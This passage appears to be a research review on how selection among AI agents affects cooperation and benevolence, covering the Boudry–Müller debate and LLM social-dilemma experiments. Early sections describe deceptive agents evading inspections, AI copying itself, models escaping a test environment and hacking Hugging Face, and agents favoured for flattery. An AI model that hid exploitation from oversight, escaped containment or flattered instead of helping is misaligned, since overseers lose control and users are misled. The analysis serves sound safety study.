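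One of their objections to the comparison with domestication is that many people now control selection. Anyone can copy and modify an open-weight model. A company may select for docility, but a platform that uses its model may then select for engagement or for evading filters. Boudry replies that these users are breeders too, even if some have bad intentions. He adds that many breeders with different tastes are less likely to produce a single selfish type. Boudry may be right about where the harm comes from, but ALLC loses out whether blind selection or a profit-seeking owner favours ALLD.

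A second objection is that farmers bred animals for traits such as fur colour or the taste of milk, which didn't make the animals harder to control, whereas developers select AI for cognitive capacity, which might make it harder to control. Boudry's counterexample is that chess programs far outplay any human and are no harder to control than they used to be. But a chess program only chooses moves on a board, while many newer agents can run code and spend money.

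In *Reply to Boudry* (2026), Müller and colleagues argue that breeding can go wrong even under human control, because developers have to judge complex systems by their behaviour and may miss rare failures. If an agent does something disastrous once in 10,000 interactions, a test of 1,000 interactions has about a 90% chance of missing it. At a million interactions a day, the same agent would fail about 100 times daily. Boudry, in *What Does AI Want?*, accepts that such testing carries risk, but notes that breeders have always judged animals by their visible traits. Unlike a dog, however, a badly behaved AI agent can act in a million places at once.

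Imperfect control can also favour agents that evade it, as antibiotics favour resistant bacteria. Suppose that one in a thousand agents that exploit people initially hides it, and that each inspection removes 99% of open exploiters but only half of hidden ones. Hidden exploiters would make up about 5% of the surviving exploiters after one inspection and 71% after two. Boudry accepts that this could happen with AI that reproduces in the wild, though he expects a long arms race, as with computer viruses, that neither side wins permanently. He thinks deception is a disadvantage among domesticated systems because developers retrain models that show signs of it, but this works only for deception that developers detect.

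Boudry also argues that a deployed language model has no interests that deception could serve, because its future doesn't depend on whether the deception succeeds. This is less convincing where owners reuse the prompts that make the most money. A lie that closes a sale can then help the prompt that produced it spread, even if the model has no interests.

Müller and colleagues cite experiments in which AI systems copied themselves without explicit instructions, or hacked other machines to do so. They acknowledge that evolution didn't produce this ability, but say it makes an ecosystem scenario possible. A reader of Boudry's later essay made a similar point about an incident in which OpenAI models broke out of an isolated test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The incident is evidence that agents can escape human control, but not yet evidence of natural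 selection, which would require varied copies to reproduce at different rates over many generations.

Both sides agree that blind selection among self-replicating AI agents would be dangerous, and Boudry supports a ban on releasing such agents. They disagree about how close such selection is. According to Hungary's HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, Müller and colleagues want central human control of AI reproduction to be "absolute and complete". Rana and Singh (2026) argue in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds* that regulators first need a measurable way to tell when a deployment has become capable of evolving.

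### An experiment with bankrupt agents

Most of this debate is theoretical, but in *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*, Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026) put language-model agents under selection and recorded what changed. Each run had 20 agents and lasted 25 rounds. The agents all used Claude Sonnet 4.6 and differed only in their system prompts, the standing instructions a model receives with each task. In each round, all the agents tried to solve the same arithmetic problem, which involved multiplying two pairs of five-digit numbers and subtracting one product from the other.

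Agents started with 1,000 units of currency and earned 100 for submitting any answer. In one market, they paid a fine of 500 for a wrong answer. In the other, there was no fine for wrong answers, but agents paid 1 unit for each token (a word or part of a word) they produced. An agent whose balance fell below zero went bankrupt and left the population. To replace it, the researchers randomly chose one of the five most profitable survivors and had Sonnet 4.6 write a variation of that survivor's prompt.

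A neutral version had no payments or bankruptcies. Each round, two randomly chosen agents left, and agents with variations of randomly chosen prompts replaced them. This showed how prompts changed through rewriting alone. The researchers ran each of the three conditions ten times.

| Condition | Accuracy, first to last round | Tokens per answer, first to last round |
|---|---|---|
| Errors fined | 37% to 94% | 312 to 443 |
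| Tokens charged | 37% to 10% | 309 to 160 |
| Neutral | 38% to 67% | 310 to 383 |

The payment rules explain why selection was so fast. An agent with accuracy a in the first market earned an average of 100 − 500(1 − a) a round, which is positive only if a is above 80%. At the initial accuracy of 37%, an agent lost an average of 215 a round and would typically go bankrupt in about five rounds. In the second market, an agent that used 309 tokens lost 209 a round, so it survived about as long.

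The agents never learned the payment rules, received no feedback and had no memory, so they couldn't plan for their market, but the prompts still adapted to it. Prompts from the first market included "Double-check your calculations", and those from the second included "Silence is mandatory". In eight of the ten runs that charged for tokens, every agent in the final population descended from a single founder.

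In the neutral runs, accuracy rose by 29 percentage points without selection. The rise wasn't statistically significant, but Pilgrim and colleagues can't rule out that rewriting tends to make prompts more elaborate. Some of the improvement in the first market, where errors were fined, may therefore have come from rewriting, although final accuracy there was significantly higher than in the neutral runs. Rewriting can't explain the collapse in the token market, because any tendency toward more elaborate prompts would have worked against it.

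### How selection changes traits that nobody pays for

Selection for short answers in the token market also lowered accuracy, even though nobody paid for wrong answers. Accuracy was strongly correlated with token use (r = 0.82 across 1,751 agents), and Sonnet 4.6 did better when it wrote out its working.

The general rule is simple. If w is the number of copies an agent leaves and u is any trait that copies inherit unchanged, selection changes the average of u by

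Δu = Cov(w, u) / w̄,

where Cov is the covariance and w̄ is the average number of copies. Even if u has no effect on w, it changes whenever it is correlated with a trait that does.

Benevolence could become more or less common because it is correlated with another trait that is under selection. Suppose that half of all sales agents give short answers and half give long ones, and that 30% of the brief agents and 70% of the long-winded ones warn customers about bad purchases. If charging for tokens leads to twice as many copies of the brief agents as of the others, they make up two thirds of the next generation. The share of agents that give warnings then falls from 50% to 43%, even though nobody objected to the warnings. If brief agents were instead more likely to give warnings, the same charge would increase the share.

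Pilgrim and colleagues didn't test benevolence, because their agents never met and so couldn't help or exploit one another. The experiment used only one model, and neither market priced both accuracy and tokens, though many real customers would. A service that gets nine answers in ten wrong would soon lose customers who check its work. The result is most worrying where nobody checks, and often nobody checks how an agent treats people other than its customers.

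Pilgrim and colleagues note that the cheap, useless agents resemble the selfish AI in Hendrycks's argument, although none of them was pursuing its own interest. They also list Grant Ramsey and Juncheng Tao among those who warn that AI may evolve in uncontrolled ways. Ramsey and Tao's 2026 paper is titled *Selfishness is not the reason evolutionary AI is dangerous*, and the token market is an example of selection causing harm without any selfish motive. If such harm is common, the evolution of AI may be unsafe even if breeders can keep AI from becoming selfish.

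### When competition produces cooperative values

Competition might also favour good values directly. In a keynote at the Post-AGI Workshop in San Diego in December 2025, the AI researcher Beren Millidge considered a future in which many AI systems compete and none dominates. He argued that human values evolved under harsh competition. Affection and friendship helped people to cooperate, while anger and envy helped them to punish cheats and resist anyone who became too powerful. He was replying to a common fear that competition among AIs will eliminate every value that doesn't help an agent gain resources or reproduce.

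He expects similar values to evolve only under certain conditions:

- Agents have roughly equal power, so that a coalition can restrain any one of them.
- They can gain by trading or working together.
- They have ways to stop defection and deception.
- They remember one another's conduct and can communicate well.
- They can't calculate the best move in every situation, so they rely on general rules such as "don't steal".

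AI agents may meet some of these conditions better than people do. They could have longer memories, exchange information faster and perhaps inspect one another's internal workings. Other conditions may fail if one system becomes far more powerful than the rest, or if agents merge instead of trading. An agent with enough computing power could also work out exactly when defecting would benefit it, and would then not need a general rule against defecting.

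Even if all the conditions hold, the values Millidge describes are closer to tit-for-tat than to unconditional cooperation. He recommends a forgiving form of tit-for-tat, though he mistakenly says it starts by defecting. Two strict tit-for-tat players who started that way would defect against each other forever. His account gives some reason to expect reciprocity among AI agents, but that reciprocity depends partly on anger at defectors.

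Commenters on the talk also raised the possibility that machines could develop trust, reputation and coalitions among themselves and leave humans out. One argued that people's habit of cooperating even when it doesn't benefit them makes them exploitable, and would fail once selfish agents that copy themselves quickly appear. Cooperation requires partners who have something to offer or some power to retaliate, and people might have neither.

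### Which payoffs would favour a benevolent agent

A benevolent agent has the best prospects if those it helps also decide which agents to keep. Suppose it uses 1 unit of resources to give a customer a benefit worth 5, and a fraction k of this benefit returns to its lineage as fees, computing power or new copies. Helping returns more to the lineage than it uses if 5k > 1, so k must be above 0.2. Mutual benefit alone doesn't explain why selection would favour AI that benefits humans, as *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (2026) also points out.

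Customers can reward only the help they notice. If they notice half of it, k must be above 0.4. Selection by customers can also favour flattery over benevolence. If customers can't tell the difference, an agent that gives up 0.2 instead of 1 to make them feel just as well served will do better than one that really helps them.

The rewards may also change from one period to the next. The same paper models selection for long-run growth and finds that a mixture of behaviour that benefits humans and self-directed behaviour can grow faster than either alone. For example, if people reward help in half of all periods, helpful copies might double in those periods and halve in the others, while self-directed copies do the reverse. A lineage of only one type then doesn't grow in the long run. A lineage that splits its copies equally between the two types before each period grows by 25% every period,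 since (2 + 0.5)/2 = 1.25. Rewarding help only occasionally may thus produce agents that help only some of the time.

A benevolent agent does worst when it helps agents that compete with it for the same resources. A defector's lead over ALLC is c + b/(N − 1), as before, so it is much larger when there are few competitors.

| Competitors (N) | Defector's lead over ALLC, per round |
|---|---|
| 100 | 1.05 |
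| 10 | 1.56 |
| 5 | 2.25 |
| 2 | 6 |

With only two competitors, the helper loses 1 and its rival gains 5, so a larger benefit puts the helper further behind. This would happen to an agent that gave useful code or customer leads to a rival service if the two were competing for one contract.

Human customers don't usually compete with AI agents for a place on a company's servers, so an agent that helps them loses only c, before any reward. That could change if AI agents began to earn and spend money for themselves and had to outbid people for electricity or land. Helping people would then strengthen the agents' competitors, and selection would favour helping only if people still decided which agents to run or gave enough in return.

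## Experiments with populations of language-model agents

The agents in Pilgrim and colleagues' simulated market did not interact directly. In other experiments, language-model agents play social dilemmas against each other, and those with higher payoffs become more common. These experiments are closer to the theory, but few of the agents that researchers call "cooperative" or "benevolent" help unconditionally.

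### Models that write whole strategies

In *Will Systems of LLM Agents Cooperate*, Willis, Du and colleagues (2025) asked OpenAI's GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet to write complete strategies for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. Earlier work had found that language models choosing one move at a time often miss simple patterns, such as an opponent copying their last move. Each model wrote 25 aggressive, 25 cooperative and 25 neutral strategies in plain English. GPT-4o then translated all of them into short programs that chose each move based on the history of the match.

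Matches lasted 1,000 rounds. In each round, two cooperators earned 3 points each and two defectors earned 1 each. When a defector faced a cooperator, the defector earned 5 and the cooperator earned 0. This is a Prisoner's Dilemma but not a donation game, because defecting earns 2 more points than cooperating against a cooperator but only 1 more against a defector.

The programs then competed in a Moran process with 12 agents. Each agent had an attitude and picked one of that attitude's 25 programs at random before every match. An agent's fitness was its total payoff against all the others. A run ended when all 12 agents had the same attitude. Balanced runs started with four agents of each attitude. The other runs started with eight aggressive agents and two of each of the other two attitudes. If attitude made no difference, aggressive agents would win 33% of the balanced runs and 67% of the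 others. In some runs, noise reversed each move with a probability of 10%.

Zúñiga Bolívar (2026) extended this protocol to four newer models, with 500 runs per condition instead of 100. The table shows how often aggressive agents won when the models received the simplest of three prompts.

| Model | Balanced start | Balanced, with noise | Aggressive majority | Aggressive majority, with noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
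| *If attitude made no difference* | 33% | 33% | 67% | 67% |
| GPT-4o | 14% | 16% | 66% | 59% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 4% | 15% | 36% | 41% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2% | 24% | 12% | 60% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2% | 20% | 24% | 61% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 14% | 31% | 36% | 63% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 2% | 14% | 22% | 52% |

Aggressive agents never did better than chance with this prompt, though noise brought them close to chance in several cases. With other prompts, Gemini 2.5 Flash's aggressive agents won up to 77% of the runs that combined noise with an aggressive majority.

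### What "cooperative" meant

Claude Sonnet 4.6's cooperative agents cooperated with each other in 99% of rounds but with aggressive agents in only 30%. The figures for GPT-5.4 Mini were 100% and 3%. Willis and colleagues had noticed that the cooperative strategies in their experiment broadly followed tit-for-tat. The success of these agents is therefore evidence for reciprocity rather than unconditional help.

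The payoffs show how much this matters. At the start of a balanced run, each agent has 11 opponents. From the payoffs that Zúñiga Bolívar reports for Claude Sonnet 4.6, a cooperative agent averages 2.59 points a round and an aggressive one 1.64. Suppose instead that the eight cooperative and neutral agents played ALLC and the four aggressive ones played ALLD. The averages would then be

ALLC: (7 × 3 + 4 × 0)/11 = 1.91

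ALLD: (8 × 5 + 3 × 1)/11 = 3.91

The aggressive agents would start with twice the payoff of the others, instead of well behind.

The aggressive agents were not simple defectors either, and many were probably reciprocators that defected first. Claude Sonnet 4.6's aggressive agents earned 1.89 a round against cooperative agents, which earned almost exactly the same. Each side cooperated 30% of the time, so payoffs that high are possible only if the two almost never cooperated in the same round. This pattern occurs when a TFT player meets a player that defects first and then copies its opponent, because they take turns defecting. Two players that both defect first and then copy would defect against each other forever, and Claude Sonnet 4.6's aggressive agents never cooperated with one another.

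Neutral agents behaved almost exactly like cooperative ones. Once the aggressive agents had died out, the two remaining groups earned nearly equal payoffs, so chance largely decided which took over. Zúñiga Bolívar reports that cooperative agents won more often than either rival in ten of twelve combinations of model and prompt. Because chance affects that count, the aggressive agents' low win rate is a better measure.

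The protocol also leaves out the gradual spread of unconditional programs among reciprocal ones, which in theory is the greatest threat to reciprocators. This spread can't happen because selection acts on attitudes rather than on individual programs. An attitude that has died out can't return, and a run stops as soon as one attitude wins, so a win for cooperative agents doesn't show that they could keep out later defectors.

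### Noise, prompts and translators

Noise hurts these cooperative agents for the same reason that it hurts TFT. Two TFT players whose moves go wrong 10% of the time average 2.25 points a round in this game, while two ALLC players would average 2.89. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's cooperative agents averaged 2.99 with each other without noise and 2.07 with it. Willis and colleagues suggest that noise also helps aggressive agents because a defection might be an accident. This weakens the case for retaliating, so a restrained aggressor can get away with more defections.

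One of the other prompts asked the model to criticize its strategy and rewrite it. In runs without noise, this raised the share of runs won by Claude Sonnet 4.6's aggressive agents from 2% to 23% when the starting population was balanced, and from 12% to 59% when most agents were aggressive. Zúñiga Bolívar treats this as a warning that better prompting can make aggression more viable. But the rewritten aggressive agents scored 2.43 points a round with each other, up from 1.00, so they had started to cooperate. When they won a run, the final population was scoring most of the 3 points a round that full cooperation yields.

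In the May 2026 study, the model that wrote a strategy usually also translated it into code, so differences between companies might have reflected programming skill. *Not a Monolith* (Zúñiga Bolívar, August 2026) removed this problem by having GPT-5.4 Mini translate the strategies of four Chinese models. With the simplest prompt and no noise, the share of balanced runs won by aggressive agents ranged from 1% for Alibaba's Qwen3-Max to 9% for DeepSeek V4 Pro. The four models averaged 5%, the same as the four Western models in May. Differences between the Chinese companies were larger than the difference between the Chinese and Western groups.

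Qwen3-Max showed the purest reciprocity. Its aggressive agents never cooperated, and its cooperative agents cooperated with them in 0.1% of rounds and with each other in every round. Aggressive agents won 1% of its balanced runs without noise and 44% with noise. The highest win rate for aggressive agents in any Chinese model was 80%, for GLM-5.1 with noise, an aggressive majority and a prompt that disguised the game as a real-world scenario.

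Cooperative agents were the most frequent winners in six of the twelve Chinese combinations, compared with ten in May. The lower count probably doesn't reflect a weaker tendency to cooperate, because it rose from six to nine when DeepSeek V4 retranslated about a tenth of the strategies. Every combination that changed had been a close contest between cooperative and neutral agents. The share won by aggressive agents under the simplest prompt changed by at most 4 percentage points.

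### Cooperation among agents told to be selfish

*CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested six models: GPT-4o, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5, a small Qwen model, and Gemini 3 Flash with and without step-by-step reasoning. The models chose their own moves in four social dilemmas, including a Prisoner's Dilemma in which a player who cooperated gave up 1 point and the other player gained 2. Every model had instructions to maximize its own points, so the experiment tests whether selfish agents find cooperation worthwhile and doesn't measure benevolence.

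In single games, the newer models almost always defected. GPT-4o cooperated about half the time in three of the games and about 20% of the time in the fourth, where players contribute to a common pot. Tewolde and colleagues then applied replicator dynamics, starting with equal shares of the six models, and GPT-4o died out.

They also tried four arrangements meant to make cooperation pay:

- **Repetition:** the same players meet again with a probability of 80% after each round.
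- **Reputation:** players change partners every round but see a record of each new partner's past moves.
- **Mediation:** players can let a third party move for them, under rules they all know in advance.
- **Contracts:** players can agree on payments that depend on what each of them does.

On the scale below, 0 is what players earn if everyone defects and 1 is what they earn if everyone cooperates.

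| Arrangement | Average score with equal shares | Average score after selection |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Repetition | 0.59 | 0.99 |
| Reputation, partner's record only | 0.32 | – |
| Reputation, with records of the partner's partners | 0.23 | – |
| Mediation | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Contracts | 0.80 | 1.00 |

Under repetition, mediation and contracts, selection raised the frequency of cooperative outcomes to 90–100%. Tewolde and colleagues couldn't calculate the effect of selection under reputation, because partners changed every round. The result for repetition fits the theory, since the 80% chance of another round was well above the 50% (c/b) that TFT needs here to keep out constant defectors. Selection therefore favoured cooperation where defecting was penalised, but removed the most cooperative model where nothing protected cooperation.

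GPT-4o did badly in the way that ALLC does. Its average score without any arrangement was −0.13, lower than if everyone had defected, and its score against the population left after selection was −0.34. But its reasoning doesn't suggest kindness. In some cases it worked out that one move was always better and then chose at random anyway, to "stay unpredictable". Selection removed this poor judgement just as it would have removed benevolence.

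Claude Sonnet 4.5 is a better example of niceness lowering an agent's own score. With contracts available, it scored 0.56 on average, while both versions of Gemini 3 Flash scored above 1, more than they would have scored under full cooperation. Tewolde and colleagues describe Claude as sometimes "overly nice" in this setting. Its score rose to 0.80 against the population left after selection, where occasional defectors were rarer.

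Contracts can in principle protect even an unconditional cooperator (ALLC). If a contract requires anyone who defects against a cooperator in this Prisoner's Dilemma to transfer 2 points to the cooperator, defecting against a cooperator earns 1 point instead of 3, while cooperating earns 2 whatever the other player does. ALLC is then no longer exploitable, although it never retaliates. This protection requires someone to enforce the transfer, and ALLC has to accept the points.

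### Reputation across generations

Reputation had worked better in an earlier experiment. *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents* (Vallinder and Hughes, 2024) had 12 agents play a game in which a donor gives up any share of its resources and the recipient receives twice that amount. No two agents met more than once, but donors could see how much the recipient had given in its last turn as donor, how much the agent it gave to had given before that, and so on for up to three steps. After 12 rounds, the richer half survived. Six new agents then read the survivors' strategies, wrote their own and joined them. The experiment ran for ten generations.

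Populations of Claude 3.5 Sonnet became more generous on average, those of Gemini 1.5 Flash changed little, and those of GPT-4o became slightly less generous in all five runs. Cooperation developed in only three of the five Claude runs. First-generation donations averaged 50%, 53% and 54% in those three runs and 44% and 47% in the other two. Vallinder and Hughes suggest that cooperation collapses if it starts below some threshold. The mixture of TFT and ALLD also has such a threshold, but five runs are too few to locate one for Claude.

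One Claude strategy from the tenth generation opened by donating 62% and gave less to partners who had been stingy. It gave 25% even to a partner who had given nothing, so it combined generous reciprocity with a small unconditional part. A GPT-4o strategy from the same generation opened by donating 6%.

Vallinder and Hughes found that Claude cooperated less when it could see only one step back, but in CoopEval, longer records reduced cooperation. CoopEval's models cooperated less with partners that had just cooperated than with partners that had no history. Differences in design could explain the conflicting results. Vallinder and Hughes gave each population a single model and passed successful strategies from one generation to the next, so a shared way of judging partners could develop. CoopEval mixed six models that inherited nothing from one another.

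The ranking of companies by how cooperative their models are has also changed. Claude was the most cooperative model in 2024 and OpenAI's GPT-4o was the least, but OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Mini was the most cooperative of the four models that Zúñiga Bolívar tested in May 2026.

### Why larger groups favour selfish agents

*Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (Willis, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reported a much gloomier result. It simulated 512 users, each of whom chose one of three small models and told it to be either "collective" or "selfish". The models again wrote strategies as programs, which played 20 rounds in groups of 4 or 64. Users then compared payoffs with randomly chosen others and tended to copy those who had done better. Each simulation ran for 2,000 generations.

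There were three games. In the public goods game, players contribute to a pot that is doubled and split equally among everyone. In the collective risk game, everyone benefits if at least half the group contributes. In the common pool game, players harvest a resource that regrows unless they take too much. Welfare in the table runs from 0% for the worst possible total payoff to 100% for the best.

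| Game | Groups of 4: collective users | Groups of 4: welfare | Groups of 64: collective users | Groups of 64: welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public goods | 40% | 65% | 11% | 4% |
| Collective risk | 18% | 57% | 9% | 23% |
| Common pool | 56% | 91% | 19% | 15% |

This seems to contradict the success of cooperative agents in the two-player experiments. Zúñiga Bolívar notes the tension and leaves open whether population size or the selection method explains it. Population size can't explain the contrast within this table, because there were 512 users in both cases. Group size is a more likely cause. A player who contributes 1 unit to the public good gets back 2/n in a group of n, a net loss of 0.5 in a group of 4 and 0.97 in a group of 64. Reciprocity also becomes less targeted, because these players saw only how many others had contributed and could punish a free rider only by withholding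 help from the whole group.

Willis and colleagues suggest another reason why small groups did better. Some groups of four happen to consist entirely of collective agents, a form of assortment, and these groups do very well. If this were the main reason, playing more games per generation should weaken the effect, because luck would even out. Raising the number of games from 4 to 16 barely changed the results, so chance grouping probably explains only a small part of the difference.

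The "collective" agents also reciprocated. Willis and colleagues requested this attitude with four different words, including "benevolent" and "altruistic". For each model, they published the program closest to the average in the public goods game. Claude Haiku 4.5's "altruistic" program always contributed if at least half of the others had just done so, but only 25% of the time if almost nobody had. GPT-5.4 Mini's "benevolent" program stopped contributing when fewer than half of the group contributed, until the others' contributions recovered. Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite's program also stopped, but then had a 50% chance of contributing again each round.

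These models may interpret benevolence as conditional, but the prompt also favoured conditional strategies. It called for a strategy "adaptive and robust to a wide range of opponent behaviours", and an unconditional rule would not have been adaptive.

### Giving that helps nobody

*Cooperation Without Adaptation* (Huynh, Pham and colleagues, October 2026) described agents that came closer to giving unconditionally. Six players started with 40 units each and contributed 0, 2 or 4 in each of ten rounds. If the total reached 120, they kept whatever they had left; otherwise, they lost everything with probability p. Splitting the target equally leaves each player with 20 units. If nobody contributes, each player keeps an average of 40(1 − p), so reaching the target is worthwhile for the group only if p is above 0.5.

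Four of the five models contributed about 20 units at every level of risk above zero. Four of the five also contributed when there was no risk. The table shows their average contributions without risk, first with the original prompt and then with a neutrally worded one that said that only the player's own final payoff mattered.

| Units contributed out of 40, at zero risk | Original prompt | Own payoff stated as the goal |
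|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 20.9 | 0.3 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 20.0 | 1.4 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.0 | 0.2 |
| Qwen3-235B | 18.0 | 4.8 |
| Grok 4.20 | 37.4 | 36.7 |

At zero risk, a contribution leaves the giver with less and benefits nobody, so concern for others can't explain it, even though it looks like generosity. Neutral wording alone made little difference for most models, so three of them stopped giving mainly because of the stated goal. Several models could also correctly identify which choice earned more at a given risk, but kept contributing the same amount.

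Grok 4.20 came closest to unconditional giving, and others took advantage of it. In mixed groups, every other model earned more than Grok. GPT-5.6 Luna's contribution fell to 10.5 units when its five partners were all copies of Grok. But Grok's extra contributions also helped some groups reach the target. Five copies of Qwen3-235B usually missed it because they stopped contributing in the last round, but they reached it in most games when one Grok was added. Grok's generosity depended on the wording of the prompt, and one rewording reduced its contribution to about 20 units.

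Huynh and colleagues then used the measured payoffs to simulate selection between models. With a population of six, which is a single group, selection favoured Qwen3-235B, the model that gave the least relative to its partners. At a risk of 90%, groups selected this way reached the target 47% of the time, compared with 76% for groups of models picked at random. With a population of 30, selection at moderate and high risk favoured Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, which gave almost an equal share. At low risk, selection favoured Qwen3-235B at both population sizes.

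The reason is that in a population of six, anything an agent contributes to the group also helps all its rivals, so the smallest contributor always comes out ahead. The same effect makes a defector's lead over ALLC so large when there are few competitors. In a larger population, a group that fails also falls behind other groups. The switch to Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite occurred with as few as seven or eight agents, though it disappeared under some changes to the model, such as weaker selection.

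Willis and colleagues found that enlarging the groups that played together hurt cooperation. Huynh and colleagues kept groups at six and found that enlarging the population that competed could help it. The results are compatible because one study varied group size and the other varied population size.

### Do toy dilemmas tell us anything about advanced agents?

In the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Agent Properties for Safe Interactions*, Cecilia Elena Tilli argues that toy experiments with current language models can't provide robust evidence of how advanced agents will behave in the real world. The games are too simple and probably appeared in the models' training data. Small changes in wording can change a model's behavior. Models may cooperate because they are bad at pursuing goals, which would make their cooperation falsely reassuring. They may also behave differently when they recognize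 a test.

The experiments support much of this. A request to revise a strategy increased more than tenfold the share of balanced runs won by Claude Sonnet 4.6's aggressive agents. GPT-4o cooperated partly out of confusion, and four models paid into a pot that protected nothing. Even when Willis and colleagues disguised the Prisoner's Dilemma as a story about trade or diplomacy, the models seemed to recognize it and wrote strategies from game theory. Having a model write a program only partly avoids the problem of test recognition, because the program can't tell whether it is in a test but the model writing it still might.

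Tilli proposes studying separate properties of agents, such as altruism, trustworthiness and exploitability, and then working out how each one affects their interactions. She accepts that simulations can help to test such predictions. The experiments are more useful as tests than as forecasts. For example, the theory predicts that selection will remove agents that cooperate when nothing protects cooperation, and that it will favour cooperation when defectors lose future help. CoopEval confirmed both predictions with agents that nobody had designed to fit the theory. The first prediction doesn't depend on why an agent cooperates, because selection acts on what the agent earns.

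Researchers could easily test unconditional benevolence more directly by instructing some agents to help every partner whatever happens, checking that they do, and putting them in the same population as reciprocators and defectors. Allowing individual strategies to mutate would also show whether unconditional helpers spread by chance among reciprocators and then allow defectors to spread. None of these experiments included both this mix of agents and mutation.

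## Whether benevolent values require unconditional cooperation

When Willis and colleagues asked language models for "benevolent" strategies, one model wrote a program that stopped contributing when too few others did. That program fails to meet the request only if benevolent values require unconditional cooperation. Whether they do depends on what an agent wants and on how its help affects what others do later.

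### From values to conduct

A simple way to describe benevolent values is to give an agent the utility

U = own payoff + α × the other player's payoff.

The weight α is 0 for a selfish agent and 1 for an agent that weighs both players equally. Wang and Wu (2023), in *Preference Evolution under Partner Choice*, call the second kind of agent "efficient" because it cares only about the pair's total payoff. They also describe a "behavioral" type, which wants to play one particular action and so could play ALLC without caring about anyone.

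In a single round of the donation game, helping lowers the agent's own payoff by c and raises the other player's by b. If the agent gives the other player's payoff a weight of α, helping changes its utility by αb − c, so it helps if αb > c. With b = 5 and c = 1, it helps if α exceeds 0.2. The condition doesn't depend on the other player's move, so the agent helps a defector as readily as a cooperator. It has the same form as Hamilton's rule, with α in place of assortment.

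In a repeated game, the agent may also care about the help its partner gives. Each time the partner helps, the agent gains 5 and the partner loses 1, so the agent's utility rises by 5 − α. An agent with α between 0.2 and 5 therefore wants both players to help as often as possible.

| Weight α | In a single round | Against a selfish partner who responds to incentives |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.2 | Defects | Prefers extortion to an equal exchange |
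| Between 0.2 and 5 | Helps | Prefers mutual help, and will retaliate to get it |
| Above 5 | Helps | Prefers to let the partner take without giving |

An agent would prefer to let a selfish partner exploit it only if it valued the partner's welfare more than five times as much as its own. An agent with α = 1 values both equally, so it counts every act of help as a gain of 4 points, whoever performs it.

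### A defector who never changes

Suppose the partner defects whatever the agent does. Each act of help still adds 4 points to the pair's total, so ALLC produces 40 points over ten rounds. TFT stops helping after the first round and produces only 4.

An agent with α = 1 therefore helps in every round. Retaliation would leave the partner 5 points worse off each round and the agent 1 point better off, without improving anyone's conduct. Such a partner may be unable to return help, like an unconscious patient, rather than hostile.

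### A defector who responds to incentives

A partner that maximizes its own score will defect against an agent that always cooperates (ALLC), and the pair then earns a total of 4 points a round. If the agent plays tit-for-tat (TFT) and games last long enough, the same partner scores higher by cooperating, and the pair earns 8. A benevolent agent therefore retaliates against defection, or at least makes clear that it would.

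This leaves the partner worse off, with 4 points a round instead of 5, but the agent earns 4 instead of −1. An impartial agent accepts the partner's loss because its own gain is larger.

Retaliation has a price if the partner is slow to respond. Each round of mutual defection produces nothing, whereas continued help would have produced 4. If the partner needs k such rounds before it starts to cooperate, retaliation raises the expected total only if

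8δᵏ/(1 − δ) > 4/(1 − δ), or δᵏ > 1/2.

With δ = 0.9, the agent should be willing to hold out for up to six rounds.

Often the agent won't know whether its partner can change. It could refuse once and go back to helping if the partner still defects. Suppose one refusal has probability p of making the partner cooperate from then on. Over a game that lasts ten rounds on average, refusing once gives an expected total of 36 + 36p, compared with 40 from helping throughout, so it is worth trying if p is above 1/9, or about 11%. However, a selfish partner who knew that the agent would give up after one refusal could keep defecting until the help resumed.

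### Defectors who multiply by what they take

Help can also change the number of defectors. In a population of ALLC and ALLD players, replacing one cooperator with a defector removes one act of help, and so 4 points, from the population in every later round.

Helping a defector adds 4 points now. If it also has probability p of causing such a replacement, and the replacement lasts L rounds, the expected loss is 4pL. An agent with α = 1 that cares about everyone in the population should refuse if pL > 1. For example, if one gift in a hundred leads to a replacement, giving does more expected harm than good when the replacement lasts more than 100 rounds.

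The calculation understates the harm because the new defector can displace more cooperators. The population size is fixed, so the calculation also does not cover whether the existence of additional defectors would be good in itself.

Pure benevolence therefore implies unconditional cooperation (ALLC) only when the agent's conduct affects neither how others behave nor how many of them there are. Otherwise, the agent has to weigh those effects, which sometimes favour helping. For example, if help would make a defector grateful enough to start helping others, a benevolent agent has an extra reason to be generous. The program that stopped contributing may still have been a reasonable attempt at benevolence.

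### When selection acts on goals

In the earlier models, strategies spread directly. In models of preference evolution, agents inherit goals and choose their own actions. Their goals shape how they act, and the resulting payoffs determine which goals become more common. Alger (2022) points out in *Evolutionarily stable preferences* that goals can guide an agent even in a completely new situation.

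This freedom doesn't protect benevolent values when strangers meet at random for a single round and can't see one another's goals. An agent with α = 1 helps everyone and a selfish agent helps nobody, so they earn the same payoffs as ALLC and ALLD. The benevolent agent earns 1 point less than the selfish one, so its values die out along with its behavior. Alger reports that, in general, agents who maximize their own payoff prevail under these conditions.

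### Homo moralis

Selfishness can lose its advantage if agents tend to meet their own type. Alger and Weibull (2013), in *Homo Moralis*, asked which goals would then survive. They considered any continuous utility function and found that selection favours a mixture of selfishness and a kind of morality. An agent with these goals, which they call *Homo moralis*, maximizes

U = (1 − κ) × (payoff given the partner's actual move) + κ × (payoff if the partner made the same move).

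The second part represents "the right thing to do", in the spirit of Kant's principle of acting only on rules one could want everyone to follow. The weight κ is the agent's degree of morality. At κ = 0 the agent is selfish, and at κ = 1 it ignores what its partner actually does.

In the donation game, cooperating lowers the first payoff by c and raises the second from 0 to b − c. This changes utility by −(1 − κ)c + κ(b − c), which simplifies to κb − c. *Homo moralis* therefore cooperates if κ is above 0.2, as an altruist does if α is above 0.2.

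Alger and Weibull's main result is that the stable degree of morality equals the degree of assortment, r. To see why, imagine a few newcomers with different goals. They meet their own kind with probability r and residents otherwise, so a newcomer who plays y among residents who play x earns on average

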